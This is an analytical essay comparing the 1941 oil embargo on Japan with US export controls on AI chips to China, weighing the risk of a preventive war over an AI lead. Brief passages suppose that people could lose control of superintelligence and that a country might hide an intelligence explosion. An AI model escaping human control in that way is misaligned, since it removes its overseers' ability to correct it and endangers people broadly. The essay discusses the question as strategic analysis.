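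Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991, and found support for it in 86.7 percent of them. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham objects that this sample contains only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). It leaves out long stretches of peace, such as relations between Britain and the United States after 1896. The sample can therefore show that leaders often worried about trade before a war, but not how often the same worry passed without one, which is what matters for predicting an attack.

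Fordham also thinks Copeland gives too little weight to politics inside Japan. Years of assassinations and other pressures had helped decide who led the country in 1941, even if those leaders did not talk about domestic pressure at the time. Different leaders might have accepted a smaller role for Japan. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, criticise work like Copeland's for not explaining where expectations about trade come from. Japan's came partly from its own behaviour, since each conquest gave the United States another reason to restrict exports.

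### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States began requiring licences for sales of certain advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has since both loosened and tightened its policy. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 is powerful but not Nvidia's best chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for such chips case by case.

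The US then closed a large gap in its chip export controls. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips had still been able to rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has treated remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large numbers of them. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get licences or cut off their customers. The administration was divided over chip sales, and it announced the rule the same week Trump was due to visit China, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

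Many chips reach China anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips there, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is roughly seven times the computing capacity of the Abilene site at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that American lawmakers are asking whether officials mishandled an inquiry into chips diverted through Singapore.

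Even so, China has much less compute than the United States. The United States had about three-quarters of the world total in 2025, so China had at most about a quarter, and probably less because Europe, Japan and the Gulf states have some too. The count may miss smuggled chips, though.

China's factories cannot yet make up the difference. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former American official Chris McGuire compares Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and press reports implied about 300,000, though other estimates ran into the millions. Nvidia expected to make about 5 million, each probably five or six times as powerful as one of Huawei's. On the two lower estimates for Huawei, Nvidia was adding around 80 to 150 times as much computing power a year as Huawei was.

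McGuire expected the gap to widen. Based on the two companies' published plans, Nvidia's best chip in late 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's, and Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips that year to match Nvidia's total output. McGuire made these projections in 2025. He had worked on the issue in government and supports the controls, but his main reason for expecting a wider gap is hard to dispute. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. In 2019, Huawei designed an AI chip that was the most powerful in the world on paper, and had TSMC make it. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024.

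China has some power to retaliate, and in October 2026 it published its own draft export controls on AI technology. Japan was in a weaker position in 1941. Silk was its only substantial export to the United States, and Welles noted that the American military needed no more of it.

### Who compares chips with oil

Ray Dalio's 2023 comparison is the best known, but not the first. Copeland drew the parallel two months before the first chip controls of October 2022, as a warning against cutting China off from Taiwanese chips. A week after the controls, James Rogan, a former American diplomat, recalled the export bans on Japan in a Washington Examiner article, *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*. He thought the controls were necessary even though they made war more likely. *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, a ChinaTalk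 podcast interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, covers similarities including Japan's search for self-reliance and the quarrels between government departments over how to apply sanctions.

Some versions of the comparison get the history wrong. Pringle (2023), in *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil*, writes that in 1940 the United States halted exports to Japan, froze its assets and stopped negotiating. A later writer in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, also dates the oil embargo to 1940. The freeze came in July 1941, after a year of partial bans, and the two governments were still negotiating that November. The mistake makes an embargo look like a sudden act that leads straight to war, when either side could have chosen differently at several points in 1941.

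Other writers describe chip controls in ways that do not fit the comparison. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, described the aim as a "high fence around a small yard". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the controls with those of the Cold War, explains this as blocking only advanced technology with military uses while other trade continues. Such controls are much narrower than measures that destroy most of a country's foreign trade. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023) considers whether tighter controls could help to deter China by prolonging its reliance on imported chips and tools. American officials wrongly hoped that Japan's reliance on American oil would help to deter it, though China has far more trade left to lose than Japan did by the autumn of 1941.

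### Why losing chips is different from losing oil

A navy burns its oil. If a country has enough in storage for 20 months and imports none, its ships stop after 20 months. If it can import half of what it uses, the stock lasts 40 months. An embargo therefore limits how long the navy can operate, and a war that uses more fuel shortens that time.

Chips already in a data centre keep working for years. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and export controls let it add only 20 a year, while its rival has 500 and doubles its total every year. After two years the country has 140 units and its rival has 2,000. The country can do more with AI than when the controls began, but it now has 7 percent of its rival's computing power, down from 20 percent.

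Such a country is falling behind in computing power but is not running out of anything. Its leaders might still fear the future, because losing relative power can be a motive for preventive war. But the controls set no deadline for acting, so the leaders can wait to see whether the gap in computing power becomes a gap in military strength. In this respect, chip controls resemble the American shipbuilding programme more than the oil embargo. That programme was going to leave Japan's navy behind even if every Japanese ship had fuel.

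Rented chips are an exception. A company that trains its models on rented chips in Malaysia can lose the use of all those chips on the day its access ends, and the November rule set a deadline much as the embargo did. Chinese developers that relied heavily on foreign data centres may struggle in February. But they could move some of the work to chips in China, while Japan's navy had no comparable substitute for imported oil.

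Better methods can also make up for some of the missing chips. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a chip with limited bandwidth that it could buy legally. According to ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication with other chips. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders despite having far less compute. Staying that close will become harder if McGuire is right about production. But so far the controls have not put China anywhere near the position of Japan in 1941, when Japanese leaders could estimate when their navy would run out of fuel.

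### The Dutch East Indies and Taiwan

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to protect its campaign for the oil of the Dutch East Indies. A country short of chips that followed Japan's example would try to seize Taiwan, where the chips come from. Bombing its rival's data centres would not get it any chips.

Copeland made this argument in August 2022, when China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. He thought China could not catch up with the United States without them. If Chinese leaders came to expect Washington to cut off the supply, they might decide to take the island before their economy declined. In June 2022, a prominent Chinese economist had said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

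The United States has since stopped TSMC from making China's most advanced AI chips, and China has not invaded Taiwan. This shows that a major power that loses access to a vital technology can respond by smuggling or renting it and building its own factories. But one case over four years cannot refute a theory about what makes war more likely, and China still receives many less advanced chips.

Taiwan would also be a much less useful conquest than the Indies. A conqueror can repair an oil well and pump from it without the previous owner's help, but Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that China could not keep Taiwan's chip factories running even if it captured them undamaged. The factories depend on ASML's machines and other supplies from the United States and its allies, and those supplies would stop at once. Many of the engineers would probably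 leave or refuse to work.

An attacker might still gain by destroying the factories. TSMC makes most of the chips that American companies design, so a war over Taiwan would slow the growth of American compute as well. China makes AI chips at home and would lose less of its new supply. It might therefore hold back American AI by attacking Taiwan, without bombing anything in the United States. But American companies would keep their large stock of existing chips, and new factories in the United States would reduce the effect. China would also lose the many other chips it buys from Taiwan, and it could expect heavy sanctions.

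It would be hard to tell afterwards how much AI had to do with such a war. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, just as Japan's ambitions in Asia were older than the embargo. Defense Priorities doubts that chips would drive China's decision either way, and worries more that American efforts to arm and defend Taiwan could lead Chinese leaders to believe they were losing their chance to take the island.

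If China invaded Taiwan, the closest equivalent of Pearl Harbor would be a surprise attack on the American ships and bases that could help defend the island. The embargo of 1941 therefore gives more reason to fear a war over Taiwan than attacks on data centres. A country would attack data centres for a different reason, to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

### Whether China could meet any terms

Japan knew what it had to do to end the embargo, even if its leaders found the terms intolerable. It is less clear what China would have to do to end the chip controls. When the Commerce Department announced them in 2022, it said that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was using supercomputers for surveillance and to modernise its armed forces. China could in principle promise not to use American chips for military work, but the United States would struggle to check. It is hard to imagine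 China promising not to compete in AI.

McGuire, in ChinaTalk's interview, describes the original approach as keeping "as large of a lead as possible". If that is the purpose of the controls, no concession by China could get them lifted. Sanctions with clear terms offer the target a way out, but a country facing controls meant to preserve a lead must either live with them or fight. Living with the chip controls is still far easier for China than living with the oil embargo would have been for Japan, since China can keep its territory, alliances and most of its trade.

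American policy has also been more flexible than that purpose suggests. The United States allowed the H200 sales in exchange for money after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, so it has been willing to bargain over chips.

In 2022, Copeland proposed a more lasting bargain in which the United States would assure China of a continued supply of Taiwanese chips but keep withholding the machines to make them. China would remain dependent, as he admits, and its leaders would have to trust a promise that the next president could withdraw. Washington loosened its controls and tightened them again within a year, which makes such a promise hard to believe. But these reversals also give Chinese leaders more reason to wait for the next negotiation instead of treating any ban as permanent.

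## Why Japan's leaders thought war inevitable

Japan's shrinking oil stock was a reason to attack only if its leaders thought they would have to fight the United States eventually. Early in 1941 the army and navy still thought they could avoid such a war. By September their ministries were telling the Emperor that it was historically inevitable.

### How the government made decisions

Japan's prime minister had no authority over the armed forces. Moriyama explains in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* that the cabinet and the two general staffs advised the Emperor separately. A single minister could also block a cabinet decision, and a cabinet that failed to agree had to resign. Because the army and navy ministers were serving officers, either service could bring down a government.

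The cabinet and the general staffs settled policy at Liaison Conferences, and held 56 of them on the decision for war between 18 April and 4 December 1941. The eight main members were the prime minister, the foreign minister, the army and navy ministers, and the chiefs and vice chiefs of the two general staffs. Six were serving officers, and General Tojo became the seventh when he took over as prime minister in October. Major decisions then went to an Imperial Conference for the Emperor's formal approval. According to Record, the Emperor almost always sat in silence while the president of the Privy Council spoke for him.

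To avoid dissent, officials wrote policy papers that each side could read in its own way. The paper of 2 July approved the move into southern Indochina, but it also called for an end to the war in China and preparations against the Soviet Union, and left the measures to be decided later. It also accepted war with Britain and the United States. Moriyama thinks this was a bluff aimed at Japan's own foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, who had refused to support the move south unless the services also planned to capture Singapore. He argues that neither service, apart from a few hardliners, was prepared for such a war.

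The agreement of 6 September was ambiguous too. Morton notes in *Japan's Decision for War* that the Japanese phrase for what would happen if diplomacy failed literally meant a decision to open hostilities. Tojo took it that way, but Prime Minister Konoe apparently did not think he had agreed to go to war.

### Oil, time and ships

After the United States froze Japanese assets in July, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. He doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time, and he advised leaving the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States. Army leaders thought that there was enough oil to fight and that leaving the alliance might not change American policy.

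By 6 September Nagano was arguing for war. He said that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and that it would rather "go down fighting". Suzuki, of the planning board, expected the blockade to make Japan collapse within two years. The army and navy ministries told the Emperor that any concession would only lead a better-armed United States to demand more.

On 24 September Nagano and General Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, asked for a decision by 15 October, citing the shortage of supplies, the weather and the time they needed to move their forces. When Tojo replaced Konoe, the Emperor told the new government to reconsider everything without regard to the September decision. After more than two weeks of almost continuous meetings, the government reached much the same conclusion. Tojo feared that Japan would be a "third-class nation" in two or three years if it did nothing,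 and Sugiyama warned that the gap in aircraft would widen especially fast.

The Japanese navy's forecasts supported this fear of decline:

| Year | Japanese naval tonnage as a share of American |
|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

The forecasts assumed no wartime losses and counted American ships in the Atlantic as well as the Pacific. They reflected the Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940, in which Congress approved a 70 percent increase in tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers, 6 battleships, 33 cruisers, 115 destroyers and 43 submarines. Few of these ships were ready by December 1941, when Japan had ten carriers in the Pacific to America's three. Japan also built more combat aircraft than the United States in 1941, 3,200 to 1,400, but in 1944 the United States built 37,500 to Japan's 8,300.

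Japan's leaders were therefore right that a war in 1944 would go worse for them than one in 1941. But they could not tell from the tonnage figures whether there would be a war in 1944.

In the autumn of 1940 Admiral Yamamoto told Prime Minister Konoe that he could "run wild" for six months or a year, but had no confidence in a longer war. About two months before Pearl Harbor he predicted several years of fighting that would use up Japan's resources, and wrote that Japan must not start a war with so little chance of success. Yet he had been planning the raid since January 1941, and he threatened to resign when colleagues thought it too risky. Presumably he believed that if Japan was going to fight regardless, it had to begin by crippling the American fleet.

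### The studies that predicted defeat

In a statement published by his office in October 2025, Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, said that the Total War Research Institute, which the cabinet had set up in 1940, and the army ministry's Akimaru unit had both predicted Japan's inevitable defeat. He asked why these predictions had not stopped the war. One reason is that Japan's leaders used both bodies mainly to work out how to fight.

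In August 1941 the institute ran an exercise in which participants played a Japanese cabinet over the following year. *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War*, an English translation prepared for the Tokyo tribunal, gives each country a letter, but most are easy to identify. The mock cabinet decided in October to seize the Dutch East Indies and invaded in mid-November. The United States and Britain cut economic ties and moved forces into position but did not declare war. In December the Americans proclaimed a neutral zone that obstructed the invasion, then sank some Japanese transports. The mock cabinet decided to attack the United States five days later.

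Later in the exercise, air raids on Tokyo burned an estimated 32,000 houses and left 172,000 victims. By July 1942 the cabinet could not agree on whether to fight the Soviet Union as well, because the military wanted more supplies than the country could produce.

The institute's studies had warned where a war would lead, but planners also took ideas from them for starting one. According to Morton, the studies called for an invasion of the Indies in November and surprise attacks on British and American possessions a month later. The studies helped the army and navy agree on a broad strategy by the middle of August.

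The Akimaru unit, named after Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru, employed well-known economists to study the economies of Japan's possible enemies. One of the economists, Hiromi Arisawa, later said that the army had burned the unit's reports because it disliked their conclusions. Makino (2015), in *『英米合作経済抗戦力調査（其二）』（陸軍秋丸機関報告書）*, shows this is wrong. One volume on the combined British and American economies turned up among Arisawa's books after his death, and Makino bought its companion from a second-hand bookshop in 2014. Papers from 1942 also mention that the unit had already distributed the study.

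In the second volume, dated July 1941, the economists looked for weak points in the two economies and found few. America's surplus oil more than covered Britain's shortage, for example, and the two countries together could produce most of the metals they needed. The main weak point was British shipping. Britain and America could build at most 2.5 million tons of ships in 1941 and 4 million in 1942, and if Germany and Italy sank more than that, Britain would lose the ability to supply itself. The economists suggested speeding this up by spreading the war to Britain's colonies. In November the Liaison Conference adopted a plan for ending the war that Makino finds very similar.

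Makino thinks a careful reader could still see from the report how reckless a war would be. But one of Akimaru's colleagues recalled that others elsewhere had decided on war and treated the research as a tactical matter. He also thought the economists had tried to please the army by adding that even such strong economies could be broken. So the unit's work seems to have forecast defeat less plainly than Ishiba suggested, and the army had little reason to suppress it.

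Officials in Japan's government could tell without a secret study that America was stronger. In *No Clear and Present Danger*, Russett (1972) writes that Japanese strategists put America's war potential at seven or eight times Japan's. Arisawa and Akimaru remembered reporting a ratio of 20 to 1, though Makino found no such figure in the surviving volumes. In *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston (2014) cites a government estimate that American industry produced 74 times as much as Japan's. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, but by any of them Japan had no hope of winning a long war by outproducing the United States.

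Japan's official plan was to make the Americans give up the war. In their paper of 6 September, the ministries conceded that it was "well-nigh impossible" to expect an American surrender. Japan would seize the resources of Southeast Asia and hold a defensive line, and might then hope that its early victories or a British surrender would change American public opinion. When asked what would happen in five years, Nagano said it was natural not to know.

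### Would America have fought for British and Dutch colonies?

When Japan's leaders called war with the United States "inevitable", they meant either that the United States would fight if Japan attacked Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, or that the two countries would end up at war whatever Japan did.

The second belief was much less justified. Roosevelt and his military chiefs were unwilling to go to war over China. Record thinks Japan could almost certainly have avoided fighting Britain and the United States if it had stayed out of Southeast Asia. But it would then have had to accept American terms or run out of oil, so war was inevitable only if Japan refused both.

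The evidence on the first belief is mixed. Only Congress could declare war, and much of the country opposed entering one. On 12 August the House of Representatives extended conscription by a single vote. Robert Sherwood, Roosevelt's speechwriter, later wondered how the president could have explained to Congress why Americans should die for Singapore or the Dutch East Indies. Harry Hopkins, an adviser to Roosevelt, recalled the president worrying that Japan would take European colonies and leave American territory alone. In August Roosevelt agreed to give Japan the clear warning Churchill had requested, but the State Department talked him out of it.

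By the end of the year, though, the administration had more or less decided to fight. In November Roosevelt asked his cabinet whether the country would support a war if Japan attacked Malaya or the Indies, and every member said yes. On 1 and 3 December he promised the British ambassador armed support. Russett adds that on the morning of 7 December, before the raid, the secretaries of state, war and the navy agreed that the United States should fight if Britain did.

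Japan's leaders did not know of these promises, which came too late to affect their decision anyway. They inferred that America would fight from three pieces of evidence: it had held military talks with the British and Dutch in Singapore, it was helping to build airfields across the Pacific, and all three governments had frozen Japanese assets together. American leaders were happy to let them believe in a joint defence plan. Russett thinks Japan's leaders were right that America would fight.

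He is probably right about the administration's intentions, but Congress would still have had to vote for war. Roosevelt might have lost the vote, or won it narrowly after a long debate. Even a delay would have helped Japan, since Yamamoto wanted only six months without interference from the American fleet.

Record writes that Japan's leaders seemed not to appreciate these difficulties. Army planners did hope to keep the United States out of the war for a while, so in August they favoured taking Malaya first and bypassing the Philippines, then an American colony. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines could then cut Japan's supply line. The two services compromised by planning to attack Malaya and the Philippines at the same time, which gave up the chance of fighting only the European empires.

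### Was the decision rational?

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, argues that Japan's decision was rational in the ordinary academic sense, because its leaders consciously sought the best result according to their own consistent values. He describes a "prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Russett largely agrees. The government reached its decision in stages, reconsidered it several times and put off its own deadlines, so a single leader's impulse doesn't explain it.

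Leaders' concern for honour is compatible with Sagan's argument. Yoshimichi Hara, the president of the Privy Council, said that giving in would throw away what Japan had won in its wars with China and Russia decades earlier. A government that values such things above its people's lives can still pursue them consistently, so Sagan's definition is easy to satisfy. It also leaves open whether Japan's leaders had good grounds for what they believed. Record himself calls rationality a "false" issue, because leaders who reason well can still make terrible mistakes.

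Japan's leaders had very poor grounds for believing that Americans would tire of the war. Rear Admiral Nakazawa described the United States as a nation of immigrants that lacked unity and would lose the will to fight after one severe blow. Half of the navy's senior officers had served abroad, most of them in Britain or America, but the army had never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy. According to Russett, the government never analysed how an attack on Pearl Harbor would affect American determination. Japan's leaders also expected the United States to go to war over other countries' colonies, which was hard to reconcile with their belief that it would lose heart after an attack on its own territory.

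The historian Eri Hotta, whose book *Japan 1941* Kingston reviews, makes a more serious objection to Sagan's view. She argues that many of the men at the conferences privately thought war with America was folly but would not say so in front of the others. They wanted to save face and relied on aggressive junior officers to draw up their plans. They also had reason to be afraid, since extremists had murdered several political leaders in the 1930s, including the finance minister Korekiyo Takahashi. Smethurst (2012), in *Japan, the United States, and the Road to World War II*, writes that shortly before young officers killed him in 1936, Takahashi had pointed out that the army and navy depended on American materials and technology.

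Rivalry between the services also discouraged honesty. The army regarded a war with America as the navy's business, and was not worried as long as the navy did not say outright that it would lose. When Konoe met the main ministers on 12 October, the navy minister would not commit himself. A clear statement from him might have forced the army to back down, or might have caused a coup. Tojo feared that concessions over China could cause a revolt in the army. Russett says this is why Tojo first proposed an imperial prince as prime minister, though Morton suspects that the army was trying to avoid responsibility.

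Sagan's account fits the arguments the leaders made to one another, and Hotta's helps explain why nobody pressed the objections. Hotta's account seems to explain more. The alternatives were bad by the autumn of 1941, but a government weighing them properly would have insisted on a straight answer from its navy.

### How the belief helped to cause the war

Record concludes that the belief that war is inevitable easily becomes self-fulfilling. Japan's leaders were sure that America would fight, so they attacked Hawaii and the Philippines, which removed any doubt that Congress would vote for war. Hopkins remembered Roosevelt's relief that Japan had struck American territory. In the August exercise, the mock cabinet also started the war with the United States, though the Americans had sunk Japanese ships first.

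Preparing for war also made diplomacy harder. In August Konoe proposed a meeting with Roosevelt. He planned to ask the Emperor, as soon as they reached a compromise, for an order that would silence opposition at home. At about the same time, American codebreakers decoded a version of the July policy paper that Matsuoka had sent to Japan's embassies. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took it as proof of bad faith and called Konoe's invitation "merely a blind". Moriyama thinks such messages deepened American distrust, partly because Stimson and others read them without expert help and missed signs that Japan was keeping its distance from Germany.

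Some American leaders were becoming fatalistic too. According to Stimson's diary, Hull said on 8 August that only a firm policy would now work with Japan and that he expected matters to come to force.

The belief that war was inevitable may not have been its only cause. If Roosevelt had kept his promise to Britain and won over Congress, a Japanese attack on Malaya alone would still have led to war with the United States. The belief explains when Japan attacked and why it chose Pearl Harbor better than it explains why the two countries were enemies.

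### What could happen elsewhere

Some of these causes were specific to Japan in 1941. Jiji Press' *Ishiba Issues Remarks over 80th Anniversary of War End* (2025) reports that Ishiba, in his 2025 statement, blamed the lack of any system of civilian control over the military. The Jakarta Post's *Ishiba stresses lessons of war civilian control* (2025) reports that he also criticised parliament and the press. Few governments today let serving officers bring down a cabinet, or have ministers who expect their own soldiers to murder them for compromising. Japan's leaders had also grown up in a country with no modern experience of defeat, and many of them believed in Japan's racial and spiritual superiority.

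Other causes can arise without such a setting. Any government can set a deadline that makes war the default, or ask its experts how to win a war without asking whether it can win. Officials in many countries keep doubts to themselves when they think a decision has already been made. Record points to the Bush administration, which presented war with Iraq as inevitable and argued for fighting before Saddam Hussein acquired nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether its members believed war was inevitable, but civilian control did not stop them from acting on that argument.

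Forecasts like Japan's tonnage forecasts would be hard to make for AI. Congress had published its shipbuilding programme, so Japanese planners could work out roughly when each class of ship would be ready. A government can count a rival's chips and data centres, but it has no comparable way of knowing what the resulting AI systems will be able to do, or when.

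## Whether governments expect to be overtaken in AI

Without such forecasts, a government that feared a rival's AI would have to rely on judgment much more than Japan's leaders did. An attack could seem worthwhile only if the government believed that the rival would build AGI or superintelligence first, keep its lead, and use that lead to dominate other countries, and that no agreement could prevent this.

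Leaders could find each of these four beliefs fairly plausible and still doubt that all of them are true. If they gave each one a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. Japan's leaders thought war with the United States was far more likely than that when they sent out their fleet.

### What would tempt a government to attack

Burdette and Demelash, whose study RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2025, offer a framework for judging how strong the temptation would be. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables they use:

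- the characteristics of the expected shift in power, such as its speed and how long it will last
- how well different ways of preventing the shift would work
- what each of them would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

They use "conflict" to mean either a war or "excessive coercive demands" from a rival that has grown stronger. This makes the situation of a government falling behind in AI somewhat more like Japan's. The government might not expect an invasion, but it could still expect demands that it would find as bad as a war.

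Two of these variables made Japan more likely to go to war in 1941. Its leaders expected a large and rapid loss of naval power, and they thought conflict was unavoidable. The other two should have deterred them, since they knew that the raid could only delay the American fleet and that a long war would probably ruin Japan. A government that is sure enough of its own decline may therefore attack even when doing so would cause it serious harm and is unlikely to work.

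In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash think the danger of an attack is greater if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. It is greater still if leaders expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to keep its advantage. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that falls behind will have time to catch up. After analysing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

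The risk of an attack therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Clark sees a dilemma in telling politicians how powerful AI might become, because it could help them prepare but could also give them a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which they say is bad for safety but makes a preventive war less likely.

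### What American and Chinese leaders have said

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his assurance that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so. The slogan implies that losing would be a disaster, but if he expects to win, he has no reason to attack anyone to avoid losing.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two years later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first.

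American policy has not always matched this language. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. They argue that a government that thought its survival depended on winning would be unlikely to sell its rival powerful chips. They also say that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which have inside knowledge of AI and an interest in policies that favour competition.

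The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is weaker. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to build superintelligence first, at least in public, and they do not see the level of secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons.

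Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and thinks the truth is a messy combination of them all. AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, but China's AI researchers and companies do not organise their work around it as Silicon Valley does, and they may never do so. According to the bank JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable systems will give it an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that widespread use of AI, especially in machines and factories, will matter more.

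If China's leaders really hold that view, they have less reason to fear an American lead in the most advanced models. Chinese developers are already a few months behind, and China has responded by building, renting and smuggling chips.

But Chinese thinking may be changing. As a counterpoint to their own view, Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Such talk does not show that China is racing to build superintelligence, or that its leaders expect the United States to build it first.

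Governments might also fear that people could lose control of superintelligence, whichever country built it. A government that feared this might want an agreement with its rival, since its own AI could cause the same disaster. It might also want to stop a reckless rival by force, even if the rival's intentions were friendly.

### Whether a lead would last

The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI could greatly speed up research. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the present pace, a country one year behind would lack technology that now takes a decade to invent.

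The survey's participants were estimating something nobody had seen, and their forecasts of when such AI would arrive have already changed a great deal. In 2023 they gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect AGI within ten years, and a few think it already exists.

Even a very large lead might not last, because a rival could steal the leading country's AI model. A model is a computer file, and a spy who copied it would save a rival years of research. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model, but usually far fewer than it would need to develop one itself. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to "reverse engineer or steal" AGI technology if China develops it first. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.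 A country that thought it could catch up in either of these ways would have less reason to attack.

A government might also not know that its rival has pulled ahead. Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. But he warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. The Perry World House volume contains conflicting views on whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

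This uncertainty could reduce the pressure to attack by a particular date. Japan's planners could work out the month their fuel would run out, but no one can calculate the month after which attacking a rival's AI programme would no longer be useful. But leaders who could not see how far their rival had got might assume the worst. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if it became evident that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. The rival would therefore have good reason to hide the explosion.

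### Whether the leader could dominate

Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically give a country geopolitical dominance. The country would have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence, and do so more cheaply than it could by other means. He describes five ways in which AGI might affect the balance of power:

- faster economic growth
- control over the information people receive
- new military capabilities
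- a large-scale loss of control over AI
- political effects within each country

Several of these could weaken the country that had AGI. For example, it might lose control of its systems or suffer political unrest as they replaced workers. A rival that waited, expecting the worst, might instead see the leader get into trouble.

For a nuclear power, the military capabilities matter most. Some analysts fear that AI could find a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stopped every missile. The leading country could then threaten its rival without fear of nuclear retaliation. Fearon has emphasised how many uncertain steps a disarming attack would need, and also argues that countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI might even help countries protect their nuclear weapons.

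Rendall and colleagues are less confident. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if nobody can currently conceive of what it would do, and they think he uses this as a reason to discount the threat. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They also mention a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

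Their reply shows that Fearon cannot rule out the danger, but not that the danger is likely. A government deciding whether to attack a nuclear-armed rival would have to weigh a speculative threat against an immediate risk of nuclear war. Fearon's arguments give it a strong reason to wait, even if he is wrong about what a superintelligence could eventually do.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked as harmless as training an AI model. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The precedent is better evidence for the risk of a dangerous crisis than for the risk of a surprise attack, because President John F. Kennedy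 chose a naval blockade over bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba and then negotiated their removal.

Even a country able to dominate its rivals might choose not to. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. American statements give China some grounds for that fear. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance". In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to win the race and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues think this plan would work only if the United States could either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm China and overthrow its government. A Chinese official might read it the same way, though Aschenbrenner was not speaking for the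 American government.

### Whether an agreement could prevent it

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A month later the historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. He thought neither the race between companies nor the race between the two governments was meaningfully regulated.

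Some Americans do not want such an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements but uses its power to stop others from enforcing the parts it dislikes. It expects AI regulations, particularly any that China proposes, to put the United States at a disadvantage and do little to calm the rivalry. Chinese officials could make a similar complaint about American promises, since Washington has often changed its chip policy.

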